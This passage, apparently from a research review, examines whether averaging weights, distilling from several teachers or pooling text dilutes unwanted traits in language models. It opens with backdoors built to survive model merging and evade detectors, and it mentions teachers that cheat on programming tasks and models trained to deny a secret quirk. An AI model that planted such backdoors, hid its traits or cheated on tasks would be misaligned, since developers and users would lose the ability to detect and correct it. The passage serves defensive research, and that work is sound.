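Most of the traits discussed so far are accidental side effects of training that nobody is trying to preserve. A backdoor, by contrast, is usually the work of an attacker who wants it to stay hidden and effective. This matters because the earlier arithmetic treats each source's deviation as random. Ten developers who make independent mistakes are unlikely to make the same one, but one attacker can publish several models with the same backdoor.

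Attackers can also build backdoors meant to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues tested one that still worked on 84% of triggered images after averaging with nine clean models, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary backdoor in the same experiment. If averaging removes ordinary backdoors, or accidental traits such as broad misalignment, that is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

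Developers can try to remove a backdoor by subtraction as well as dilution. Pawlak and colleagues made their own backdoor vector with a simple trigger and subtracted it from the merged model. This weakened the resistant backdoor but did not remove it, cutting its success rate from 84% to 51% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that editing the weights directly often damages wanted skills, because the weights behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those behind the task.

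Accidental traits are easier to find than planted backdoors because ordinary prompts can reveal them. But source models are also more likely to share accidental traits, and averaging preserves the traits they share.

Developers usually can't check whether averaging has removed a backdoor because, unlike the researchers in these experiments, they don't know the trigger. Testing only the source models can also miss the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for inputs containing a trigger. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored between 50% and 57% on the backdoored source models but at least 94% on the merged models, where the backdoor had become active.

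## Learning from the predictions of several teachers

Averaging weights works only for models that share a base, but predictions can be averaged across any teachers that divide text into the same tokens, whatever their size or history. Because these teachers can be less alike, averaging their predictions might dilute traits more than averaging weights does. In many systems described as distilling from several teachers, however, only one teacher contributes to each prediction, so no averaging takes place.

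### A trait in the averaged target

Suppose that K teachers give token v the probabilities p₁(v) to p_K(v) at some position in a text, and that their weights w₁ to w_K add up to 1. The target is the weighted mean

q(v) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(v)

and training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ student) over all positions. The student computes its probabilities from one raw score per token. If s(v) is the student's probability for v, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is

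s(v) − q(v) = Σₖ wₖ · (s(v) − pₖ(v))

so each teacher pulls the student toward its own probability in proportion to its weight. If one of ten equally weighted teachers gives 50% to a token that begins a cheating solution and the other nine give it 0%, the pulls balance when the student gives it 5%.

Some developers add up a separate divergence for each teacher instead of averaging first. Flouro and Chadwick recommend averaging first, arguing that it avoids conflicting pressures and converges faster. However,

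Σₖ wₖ · D(pₖ ‖ student) = D(q ‖ student) + Σₖ wₖ · D(pₖ ‖ q)

and the last term doesn't depend on the student. Both losses therefore have the same gradient at every step, and the student learns the same mixture.

Most behaviours take more than one token, which can make the dilution much stronger or weaker, depending on whether the clean teachers would continue a behaviour once it has begun. Suppose cheating takes two tokens and the flawed teacher gives each of them 50%, so it cheats in 25% of its answers. Picking one of the ten teachers at random for each whole answer would give a rate of 2.5%. A student that has learned the average at each position writes the first token 5% of the time. If the clean teachers give the second token 0%, its average is also 5%, and the student cheats in 0.25% of answers. If the clean teachers would always complete a cheating solution already begun, the second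 token's average is 95%, and the student cheats in 4.75% of answers.

### Three designs with one name

Developers use the term "multi-teacher distillation" for at least three designs. The last column of the table assumes that there are ten teachers, that only the programming specialist cheats, that it does so on half of its programming tasks, and that the student matches its target perfectly.

| Design | Text used for training | Target for each prompt | Student's cheating rate in programming |
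|---|---|---|---|
| Average all teachers | Any | Mean of all teachers | 5% |
| Choose a teacher for each prompt | Usually the chosen teacher's | The chosen teacher | 50% if the specialist gets these prompts |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | The student's own | The specialist for that domain | 50% |

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the third design, which the company Xiaomi used to build its model MiMo-V2-Flash. A developer first fine-tunes a general model and then trains several copies of it by reinforcement learning, one for each domain. Another copy becomes the student. It answers prompts from all the domains, and the specialist for each prompt's domain supplies probabilities for every token of the student's answer. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) writes the objective as the average, over prompts x and positions in the student's answers, of

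D(student ‖ teacher d(x))

where d(x) is the domain of prompt x. This choice of teacher by domain is called *routing*.

DeepSeek's objective is a sum over its specialists, which could describe either averaging or routing. It leads to the geometric mean discussed earlier only if several teachers score the same text. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models built with routed specialists. If so, each specialist is the only teacher in its domain.

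### Ensembles and the worst-served groups

Even when a developer averages all the teachers, the student may not behave like the average. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, studied this with models that had learned misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can score well by using the background but then does badly on the few waterbirds photographed on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is similarly linked to gender, and blond men are rare. In CivilComments, the toxicity of online comments is linked to the demographic groups they mention.

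For each dataset, Kenfack and colleagues trained large teacher networks that differed only in their random starting points. They also made debiased versions by retraining each network's last layer on a small set of examples balanced across groups. A smaller student then learned from the averaged outputs of ten of these teachers, without seeing the correct labels. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

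| Dataset and version | One small network | Vote of several small networks | Average teacher | Student of ten teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, biased | 54.1% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 46.4% |
| Waterbirds, debiased | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| CelebA, biased | 32.3% | 37.2% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| CelebA, debiased | 88.9% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 83.4% |
| CivilComments, biased | 75.5% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
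| CivilComments, debiased | 76.5% | 76.6% | 77.9% | 75.0% |

Voting helped the worst-served group in every row, though sometimes only slightly. By contrast, the student distilled from ten teachers always did worse on this group than a network of the same size trained directly on the labels, although the differences on CivilComments are about as large as the variation between runs. Debiased teachers passed on most of their improvement, raising the Waterbirds student from 46.4% to 82.9%. Comparing this student with the debiased small network is somewhat unfair to the student, because only the small network had its last layer retrained on balanced data.

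Kenfack and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the student's size, since a small network may be able to learn the easy shortcut but not everything the teachers use to avoid it. When the student was as large as its teachers, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 63.7% with biased teachers and 90.2% with debiased ones, close to the teachers' own. They also suggest that most of the teachers push the student to reduce its average error at the expense of small groups. This is plausible, because teachers that differ only in their random starting points all learn the same shortcut, so averaging their predictions doesn't remove it.

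The main comparison doesn't include a student that learned from a single teacher, so the drop may come from distilling into a small network rather than from using ten teachers. Earlier studies that Kenfack and colleagues cite found that distilling from one teacher can also widen gaps between groups.

Their correction compares each teacher's gradient with that of a model known to be biased, and gives more weight to teachers whose gradients differ from that model's. With debiased teachers, this raised worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 87.9% on Waterbirds and from 83.4% to 91.9% on CelebA. It also worked well when only one of five teachers was debiased, whereas ordinary averaging needed more debiased teachers. Averaging dilutes the influence of any single teacher, whether clean or flawed. However, developers can use the correction only if they already have a model that shows the unwanted trait.

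### What the theory guarantees

Flouro and Chadwick's framework promises that combining teachers reduces both random variation and systematic bias. It starts from five axioms about the combining rule:

- The result is a valid set of probabilities.
- A token that every teacher considers possible stays possible.
- Giving a teacher more weight moves the result toward it.
- Small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the result.
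- Each teacher's temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens its probabilities, has a consistent effect.

The axioms alone don't imply lower variance. To show that variance falls, Flouro and Chadwick also assume that each teacher's prediction is a common signal plus its own error, that these errors average zero and are uncorrelated, and that the combining rule is linear in the weights. The variance then falls as it did for the uncorrelated sources earlier, to 1/K of a single teacher's if all K teachers have equal weights and equal variance.

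For unwanted traits, the most important assumption is that the teachers' errors average to zero. Under this assumption, anything the teachers share counts as "signal", whether it is right or wrong. If all ten Waterbirds teachers rely on the background, averaging preserves that reliance in full. Flouro and Chadwick argue that averaging weakens systematic biases when they differ between teachers, but acknowledge that this benefit disappears when the teachers have identical training data and objectives.

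When errors correlate, covariance terms enter the variance, and adding teachers can't bring it below the limit derived earlier. One guarantee holds whether or not the errors correlate. For any token y,

−log q(y) ≤ −Σₖ wₖ · log pₖ(y)

If y is the correct token, the left side of the inequality is the mean's *log-loss*, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. This penalty is never larger than the teachers' average penalty. If two teachers give the correct token 90% and 10%, their average penalty is 1.20, while the mean of 50% has a penalty of 0.69. If both give it 10%, the penalty is 2.30 either way, so averaging does not reduce an error that both teachers share.

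The same inequality applies when y is an unwanted token, so the mean gives this token at least as much probability as the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. The inequality is therefore a guarantee about accuracy, not safety.

All of these results describe the averaged target, not the student that learns from it. To connect the two, Flouro and Chadwick assume a student large enough to match the target on every training example, but they note that this doesn't settle how the student behaves on new inputs. Kenfack and colleagues' results with small students show how much can go wrong between the target and the student.

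### A specialist's traits arrive undiluted

Routing removes averaging from the target altogether, and an experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues shows the difference. They trained three specialists from each of three Qwen3.5 models, one each in mathematics, programming and following instructions. They then distilled the same specialists into students in several ways. The table shows average scores on two tests of instruction following for the students that learned from their own answers.

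| Model size (parameters) | Starting model | Specialist | Student of this specialist alone | Three specialists, routed | Three specialists, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 43.3 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| 4 billion | 52.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| 9 billion | 58.1 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

With routing, the student learned about as much from the instruction specialist as it would have without the other two. It kept 50% to 65% of the specialist's improvement over the starting model. The student that learned from the average of all three kept only 23% to 31%, a little less than the third a proportional rule would predict. These figures are for a wanted skill, but the training objective is the same for skills and flaws, so a flaw that the instruction specialist shows on instruction prompts should reach the routed student in much the same way.

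Ma and colleagues found an even larger difference between routing and averaging weights. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, their routed student kept about 94% of its three specialists' improvement, compared with 33% for a plain average of the specialists' weights. Developers choose routing because it preserves what each specialist has learned, but for the same reason it doesn't dilute unwanted traits.

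Training on the student's own answers can nevertheless block some habits. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested whether students would pick up a teacher's incidental habit of reasoning in Spanish. They did in most set-ups, but not when the student wrote the text and the loss was D(student ‖ teacher). In that loss, a token's influence is proportional to the probability the student gives it. If the teacher gives a Spanish word 50% and the student gives it one in a million, the pull on that word's score is about 36,000 times weaker than under D(teacher ‖ student), assuming that the two models otherwise agree. The student may therefore not pick up a blatant habit that it never shows, but a habit it already has to some degree can grow. This doesn't protect against every hidden trait, since preferences did pass to students during on-policy distillation in the Pythia experiments described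 earlier.

### Habits that leave their domain

A routed specialist's influence also extends beyond its own domain. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined two teachers, one better at mathematics and the other at science and instruction following. Each taught the student on prompts from its stronger area. When they raised the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts from 50% to 93%, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following all fell toward that teacher's lower scores. When they swapped the teachers' roles in a second experiment, the student's scores again moved toward those of whichever teacher had more prompts.

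The pull was stronger from teachers built on the same base model as the student. In one experiment, the mathematics teacher came from a different base model, while the science teacher shared the student's base and was also very good at mathematics. Raising the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts from 24% to 76% made the student worse at mathematics on all four tests. This fits the evidence from subliminal learning that a shared starting point makes it easier for traits to pass through unrelated data. Teachers and students usually share a base model in practice, because Ma and colleagues recommend building the specialists and the student from the same model to keep training stable.

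Li, Kong and colleagues measured skills rather than flaws, but they warn that biases could spread in the same way. They advise developers not to treat routing as a safety boundary and to test the student in every domain, regardless of which domain each teacher was assigned.

*When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) traced how one teacher's habit spread to prompts it never taught. Both teachers came from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. One had learned to call software tools, such as a search function, and the other to answer the user directly. Although each prompt was routed to the appropriate teacher, the student made needless tool calls on 14.2% of the prompts that required a direct answer, compared with 4.9% for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on both kinds of example.

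The cause was a common way of saving bandwidth, in which each teacher supplied probabilities for only its 32 most likely tokens and the training loss rescaled them to add up to 100%. On prompts that required a direct answer, these 32 tokens covered 99.99% of the answering teacher's probability. But they included the token that starts a tool call only 0.4% of the time, because that teacher gave it such a low probability. When the token was missing, the loss could not directly lower the student's probability for it. On the other prompts, the tool-calling teacher always ranked the token first, so training pushed the student toward tool calls with almost no correction against them.

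Shen and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the missing token back to the answering teacher's list. Adding it only at the start of the answer barely helped, because the student began its needless calls later in the answer. Adding it at every position reduced needless calls to 3.7%. Adding a different token with a similar probability under the teacher had little effect (13.3%), so the improvement didn't come just from a longer list.

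| Training | Needless tool calls | Required tool calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of example | 4.9% | 75.5% |
| Two routed teachers | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Routed, with the largest training signals reduced | 9.0% | 86.5% |
| Routed, with the student's 32 likeliest tokens added | 7.4% | 87.0% |
| Routed, with the tool-call token added everywhere | 3.7% | 79.1% |

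Every correction also reduced the number of required calls. Adding the student's own most likely tokens seems the best compromise. It made each training step about 16% slower, but it doesn't require the developer to know in advance which token matters.

The lesson applies beyond tool calls because a clean teacher opposes a flaw mainly by giving very low probabilities to the tokens that express it, and a list of likely tokens omits them. Ma and colleagues also use short lists, but their loss doesn't rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 100%. If the student matches a list that covers 99.99% of the teacher's probability, only 0.01% remains for all other tokens combined, so their loss should indirectly keep the omitted tokens' probabilities low.

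### Which specialist dominates

Specialist models can have unequal influence on a student model even when each is given a similar number of prompts. In *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a small student learned from specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total but only 0.99% of the tokens used for training, because their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two domains. The student recovered 35.6% of the three specialists' improvement over the starting model, and the shortfall was largest in instruction following.

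Gao and colleagues first weighted the domains equally, which gave each token of an instruction answer almost 50 times the weight of a token from the other domains. They then shifted weight during training toward whichever domain had the largest gap between student and teacher, and updated the student's probabilities more often. Together, these changes raised recovery to 83.4%.

In the experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the instruction specialist again accounted for about 1% of the tokens, but it supplied 94% of the combined gradient in the 4-billion-parameter student at the start of training. This was partly because the team averaged the loss within each answer first, so short answers counted as much as long ones. But the specialist's share would still have been 88% if every token had counted equally. Its probabilities differed from the student's much more unevenly than the other specialists'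 did, and large differences produce large updates. The students gained nothing in mathematics over their starting models, even though the mathematics specialist could teach them well on its own.

The correction divides each domain's training signal by its spread, within limits. This raised the average score across all six tests by 1.17 to 2.36 points, depending on model size. On the two smaller models, cutting the instruction specialist's weight to a quarter produced most of this gain.

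The number of prompts or tokens a specialist teacher receives is therefore a poor guide to how far its flaws will spread. Measuring each teacher's share of the gradient would be better. Correcting an imbalance can also have side effects, because giving a neglected specialist more influence strengthens its unwanted traits along with its skills.

### Conflicting teachers

Disagreement between teachers was not the main reason the student fell short of their skills in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. When all three specialist teachers scored the same answers, the highest and lowest probabilities they gave a token differed by a factor of more than 2.7 for only 0.62% of tokens. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the student's total score by 0.52 to 0.75 points. Replacing the routed specialist's probabilities with an average of all three, wherever they roughly agreed, lowered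 it by 0.83 points. Rare disagreements could still matter a great deal for unwanted traits, since a single token can decide whether a model calls a tool.

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) proposes using the other specialist teachers to check the routed one. Its method strengthens corrections that the teachers agree on and weakens those on which they conflict. This should partly restore the dilution that routing removes, but it would also strengthen any flaw the teachers share.

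Conflict between teachers may be more harmful when they explain their answers in words. In *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions with explanations from up to six teachers. Beyond a certain number, adding teachers made the students less accurate, which the researchers attribute to contradictions between the explanations. With four teachers, their largest student answered 62.5% of questions correctly, compared with 63.2% when it was trained on the correct answers without a teacher. Choosing one teacher's explanation for each question raised accuracy to as much as 67.6%.

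These results don't clearly separate the effect of conflict between teachers from the effect of poor teaching. Two of the four teachers answered only about half of the questions correctly, so choosing a teacher for each question also avoided many bad explanations. When GPT-4 merged the four explanations into one, the student's accuracy rose only to 63.3%, even though it no longer had to learn from separate, conflicting texts. The quality of the teachers probably mattered more than the conflict between them.

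## Training on a pool of text written by many models

Developers often can't average their sources' weights or predictions, because the sources come from different companies that provide only text. They can instead pool text from all the sources and train one student on it. The student learns to imitate the mixture, so a habit visible in the text should appear about as often in the student's output as in the pool. A hidden trait leaves only a faint statistical trace in each example, so its strength in the student depends on whether those traces add up.

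### What the student imitates

Suppose that several sources answer the same prompts. After the beginning h of an answer, the best possible prediction for the next token v is

q(v | h) = Σₖ wₖ(h) · pₖ(v | h)

where wₖ(h) is the share of the answers beginning with h that source k wrote. When a developer averages teachers' predictions, each teacher's weight stays fixed. Here the weights change as the answer goes on, because each new token is a clue to which source wrote it.

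In the earlier example of a two-token cheating solution, one teacher in ten gives each token a 50% chance. In a pool of the teachers' text, 5% of answers contain the first token, and all of them come from the flawed teacher, so the student should give the second token a 50% chance after the first and cheat in 2.5% of its answers. This matches the average cheating rate of the ten teachers. Averaging their predictions instead gave a rate between 0.25% and 4.75%, depending on what the clean teachers would do after the first token.

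The prompt can also indicate which model wrote the answer. If one model wrote all the programming answers in a pool, its programming habits should reach the student undiluted, just as they do under routing. NVIDIA divided subjects among outside models in this way. To dilute a source's visible habits, a developer needs other sources' answers to the same kinds of prompts.

### Preference training

Developers also use pools of text for *preference training*, which teaches a student to favour one answer over another. Each example contains a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. Usually several models write the answers, and another language model judges which is better. In the common method called direct preference optimisation, training lowers

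−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with r(y) = (β/|y|) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the student gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so the student learns from the differences between the two.

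*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examined a version that needs no judge. A large model writes every chosen answer, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. This method assumes that the larger model's answers are usually better, which is often true. But the two models also differ in ways unrelated to quality.

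Suppose that the large model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the small model in a share p_r. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points has to guess which one is labelled "chosen". If exactly one answer has them, the guesser picks that one, and otherwise tosses a coin. The guesser's accuracy is

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ · [p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½ · (p_c − p_r)

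If the small model uses bullet points more often, the guesser should pick the answer without them, so the general formula for the guesser's accuracy is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently, but the formula doesn't require this. Accuracy depends only on how often just the chosen answer has bullet points minus how often just the rejected answer does, and that difference always equals p_c − p_r.

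If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points predict the label 70% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't change this. A feature can also be a good predictor when both models use it equally often overall. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of chat answers, and the small model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, bullet points don't predict the label across the whole dataset, but they predict it 90% of the time within each kind of prompt. The student can easily distinguish mathematics from chat, so it can learn a separate rule for each.

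Preference training therefore affects shared and idiosyncratic traits differently than imitation does. If both models have a habit at the same rate in every subject, the habit doesn't predict the label, so training is unlikely to strengthen it much. If only the large model has the habit, training can amplify it. A student that imitated the large model would use bullet points about 70% of the time, but a student trained on preferences can lower its loss further by favouring them more strongly than that.

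### Drawing the pairs from more models

When many models write the answers, the formula uses the average gap between the chosen and rejected models' rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The following example has four models, and the stronger model in each pair always writes the chosen answer. The last two columns show how accurately bullet points predict the label.

| Share of answers with bullet points, from strongest model to weakest | Average of the six possible pairs, used separately | All six pairs pooled |
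|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 80%, 40% | 67% | 50% |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, bullet points are unrelated to model strength, and pooling makes them useless as a clue. In the second row, stronger models use more bullet points, and pooling doesn't help at all. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies whenever a stylistic feature correlates with quality across the whole population of models.

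The same limit matters for combinations of features. A student that could recognise each model's general style could learn which models are strong, and in this example it would then predict every label correctly, even in the first row. Adding models makes this shortcut harder to learn, because the student has to recognise many styles instead of one difference, but the shortcut remains.

### Evidence from benchmarks

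Curci and colleagues started from an existing preference dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a judge. They made a second version that kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. They then trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Training on the original data raised the average score on seven benchmarks for all six models, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Training on the Qwen3 data improved three models and made the other three worse.

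Four other pairs, including one that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did little better. A mismatch between the prompts and the trained models did not cause the poor results either. The model that the original dataset was designed for gained 4.8 points from the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points from the five pairs.

Obvious surface features often distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo pairs had almost no length difference, but other features distinguished their answers. For one of them, a simple classifier that used only 11 formatting features of mathematics answers, such as bold text and numbered lists, ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one about 83% of the time. For another pair, selected as an extreme case,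 it did so essentially every time.

Students trained on the single-pair data also learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones much more accurately during training, even though their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were exploiting shortcuts. It could also mean that the judge's labels were noisier, or that the judge compared answers of more similar quality. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic features and retrain, so the evidence that these features caused the poor results is indirect.

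They also tested increasing the number of models without adding a judge. The table shows the average change across the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Single pair (average of five) | Seven models | Nine models | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
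| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The pool of nine models beat the average single pair for three of the four students, but beat the best single pair for only the first two. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since pooling averages the gaps and some pairs happen to have small ones. A developer who doesn't know which pair is best should still prefer the pool.

Much of the improvement came from IFEval, a benchmark that tests how well a model follows instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on it with nine models, compared with no gain from the average pair, but its average on the other six benchmarks fell by 0.9 points. Without IFEval, the nine models beat the average pair for only two of the four students.

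The design also changed both the number of teachers and how they were chosen. A larger model is not always better than a smaller one from another family, so Curci and colleagues ranked the nine models by their scores on IFEval and two other benchmarks, and took the chosen answers from higher-ranked models. Part of the gain on IFEval may come from choosing teachers that follow instructions well rather than from having more of them. The researchers also measured the students' skills, but not whether the students became wordier or used more bullet points. The results support using more generators, but they provide little evidence of how far this dilutes a particular habit.

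### Faint traces in a large pool

Hidden traits can't be counted in the text, so the question is how their traces accumulate. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied this in a setting where they knew the trait exactly. They gave the teacher a preference by adding a fixed vector Δ to its activations. The student's only task was to recover that vector from the teacher's number sequences. For small shifts, the student's first step is approximately

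F · Δ + noise

where F describes how strongly each possible shift would change the predictions. The noise comes from the random choice of each token, and its typical size is proportional to 1/√N for N training tokens. Students that saw the teacher's full probabilities had no such noise, and they recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences. Students that saw only the text did much worse even with tens of thousands.

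This reasoning extends to a pool in which a share f of the text comes from the biased teacher and the rest from an unbiased copy of the same model. The signal shrinks to f · F · Δ but the noise stays the same, so the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to f · √N. If the biased teacher wrote 10% of a million examples, the ratio is the same as for 10,000 examples from that teacher alone. Learning the trait equally reliably from this pool therefore takes ten times as many biased examples (100,000 instead of 10,000), which a large developer could easily obtain.

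A larger pool makes a trait's trace clearer but doesn't strengthen the trait. If a biased teacher wrote 10% of the pool, the student learns only about a tenth of that teacher's shift, however large the pool is. With several biased teachers built from the same base model, the student should learn roughly the weighted average of their shifts. A hidden trait they all share would come through in full, and opposite traits would cancel, as in weight averaging. This holds only while the shifts are small and the teachers write about similar things.

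The extra examples also have to be new. Feng and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset did not strengthen subliminal learning the way adding unique examples did. Chen and colleagues found that fresh answers to old prompts worked as well as new prompts. Both findings fit the idea that the student needs independent random draws to average out the noise. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly describes a small but consistent signal that biased samples produce and that accumulates in the student during training.

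### Diluting hidden preferences

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested dilution in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They took 10,000 number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and replaced varying shares with either random numbers or numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher. The student's preference for the animal generally grew with the share of biased data and did not appear at the strongest dilutions.

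Unbiased numbers probably don't specifically counteract the preference. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that number sequences from neutral teachers changed the probability of naming the target animal by only 0.03 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 points for sequences from biased teachers. The effect of biased teachers ranged from a rise of 9.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B to a slight fall in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so a share of biased text that is harmless for one student may harm another.

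Hu and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 sequences, so lowering the biased share also reduced the number of biased examples, to only 1,000 at a 10% share. They also used the same learning rate for every mixture, although the best rate might change with dilution. Both choices could make dilution look more effective than it would be in a much larger pool.

They also searched each dataset for its hidden trait by looking for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. In diluted data, this search began to find the animal at about the same share at which the student began to prefer it. In undiluted data from other models, including two Llama 3 models, it often found the animal even when students showed little or no preference. Adding 16 random tokens to those students' system prompt during training and testing brought out the preference. One student that seems clean after training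 on a pool is therefore weak evidence that the pool contains no hidden trait.

Dilution can also reduce the skills a student gains from its teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) replaced 5% to 20% of an animal-loving teacher's answers with answers from the weaker, unbiased student model. This reduced both the inherited preference and the student's improvement in mathematics. Repeating fewer examples worked better. Sixteen passes through 1,000 examples gave about the same mathematical ability as one pass through 16,000, but the student named the teacher's favorite animal 2% of the time instead of 34%.

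The loss of skill happens because the clean source is also the weaker one. An equally capable clean teacher should avoid this loss, and several equally capable teachers with different biases might too. Prasanna and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and others in which mixing data from differently biased teachers weakened subliminal learning, but they doubt that developers will often have several teachers that are this capable and have unrelated biases.

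### Different quirks with a common effect

Different biases can push a student in the same direction. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite city, animal or colour and trained students on the teachers' unrelated output, such as numbers, chemical symbols or code. They measured how much more probable each of 30 possible favourites had become. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other favourite gained more than the teacher's. In 508 of those cases, at least one of these was closely related to the teacher's favourite, such as a colour of similar hue.

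One student learned from a teacher that favored vermilion. By the end of training, the student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to name vermilion, but about 500 times as likely to name scarlet and more than 50,000 times as likely to name red. The ratios are this large partly because the original model almost never gave these answers. A developer who tested this student only for the teacher's known preference would conclude that the student had picked up almost nothing from the teacher.

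A pool could be riskier than it looks if its sources have different traits that push the student in similar directions. Suppose one source prefers crimson, another scarlet and a third vermilion. All three may push the student toward red, even though each named preference belongs to only one source and should fade to a third of its strength. Similarly, in the earlier result on misaligned models, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced the same broad misalignment. If four sources have shifts of equal length and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.45, their average keeps 59% of each shift along its own direction, compared with 25% if the shifts are at right angles. Zhao and Zhong measured similarities of 0.42 to 0.49 between red and its three closest colours.

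Their experiments with several traits give mixed evidence on whether related traits reinforce each other. They told single teachers to love two colours at once, using 50 pairs with similar effects on the teacher's activations and 50 pairs with opposed effects. The named colours gained about the same on average in both groups. However, one colour rose while the other fell in 58% of cases with opposed pairs, compared with 22% with similar pairs.

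In a few hand-picked cases, Zhao and Zhong added more favourites one at a time. The table shows how much more probable the first favourite became, compared with a control student. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means about 2.7 times as probable.

| Favourites, in the order added | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, scarlet, crimson, vermilion | 8.8 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
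| Red, cerulean, azure, vermilion | 8.8 | 5.1 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lion, wolf, bird, tiger | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lion, shark, squid, tiger | 5.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Red with scarlet was the only combination in which the first favourite gained more than it did on its own. In every other combination it was weaker than on its own, but lists of related favourites weakened it less than lists that included opposed ones. A later addition could restore part of the loss, as when vermilion was added to red, cerulean and azure. Reinforcement therefore seems uncommon in these cases, but related quirks can limit each other's dilution.

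These results may not carry over to a pool. A teacher that prefers both red and scarlet combines the two preferences in every sequence it writes, whereas each sequence in a pool would come from a teacher with only one of them. A direct test would train a student on sequences from separate crimson, scarlet and vermilion teachers and measure its preference for red. Until someone runs this test, developers should check a student for both its sources' known quirks and closely related traits.

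### Sources from other model families

Hidden traits pass mainly between models that share a base, so adding text from other model families to a pool should dilute those traits much as random numbers did. A developer who replaces related sources with unrelated ones therefore prevents most of the hidden transfer, but still has to deal with the new sources' visible habits, including those they all share.

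Brand names are a poor guide to which models are related in this sense. Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have a secret quirk and to deny it. When asked directly at their most revealing stage of training, students based on Llama-3.3-70B admitted to the quirk in 65% of their answers on average. Students based on Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same original pretraining but different fine-tuning, did so in 63%. Students based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same data did so in only 18%, though the model's much smaller size may also have contributed to the difference.

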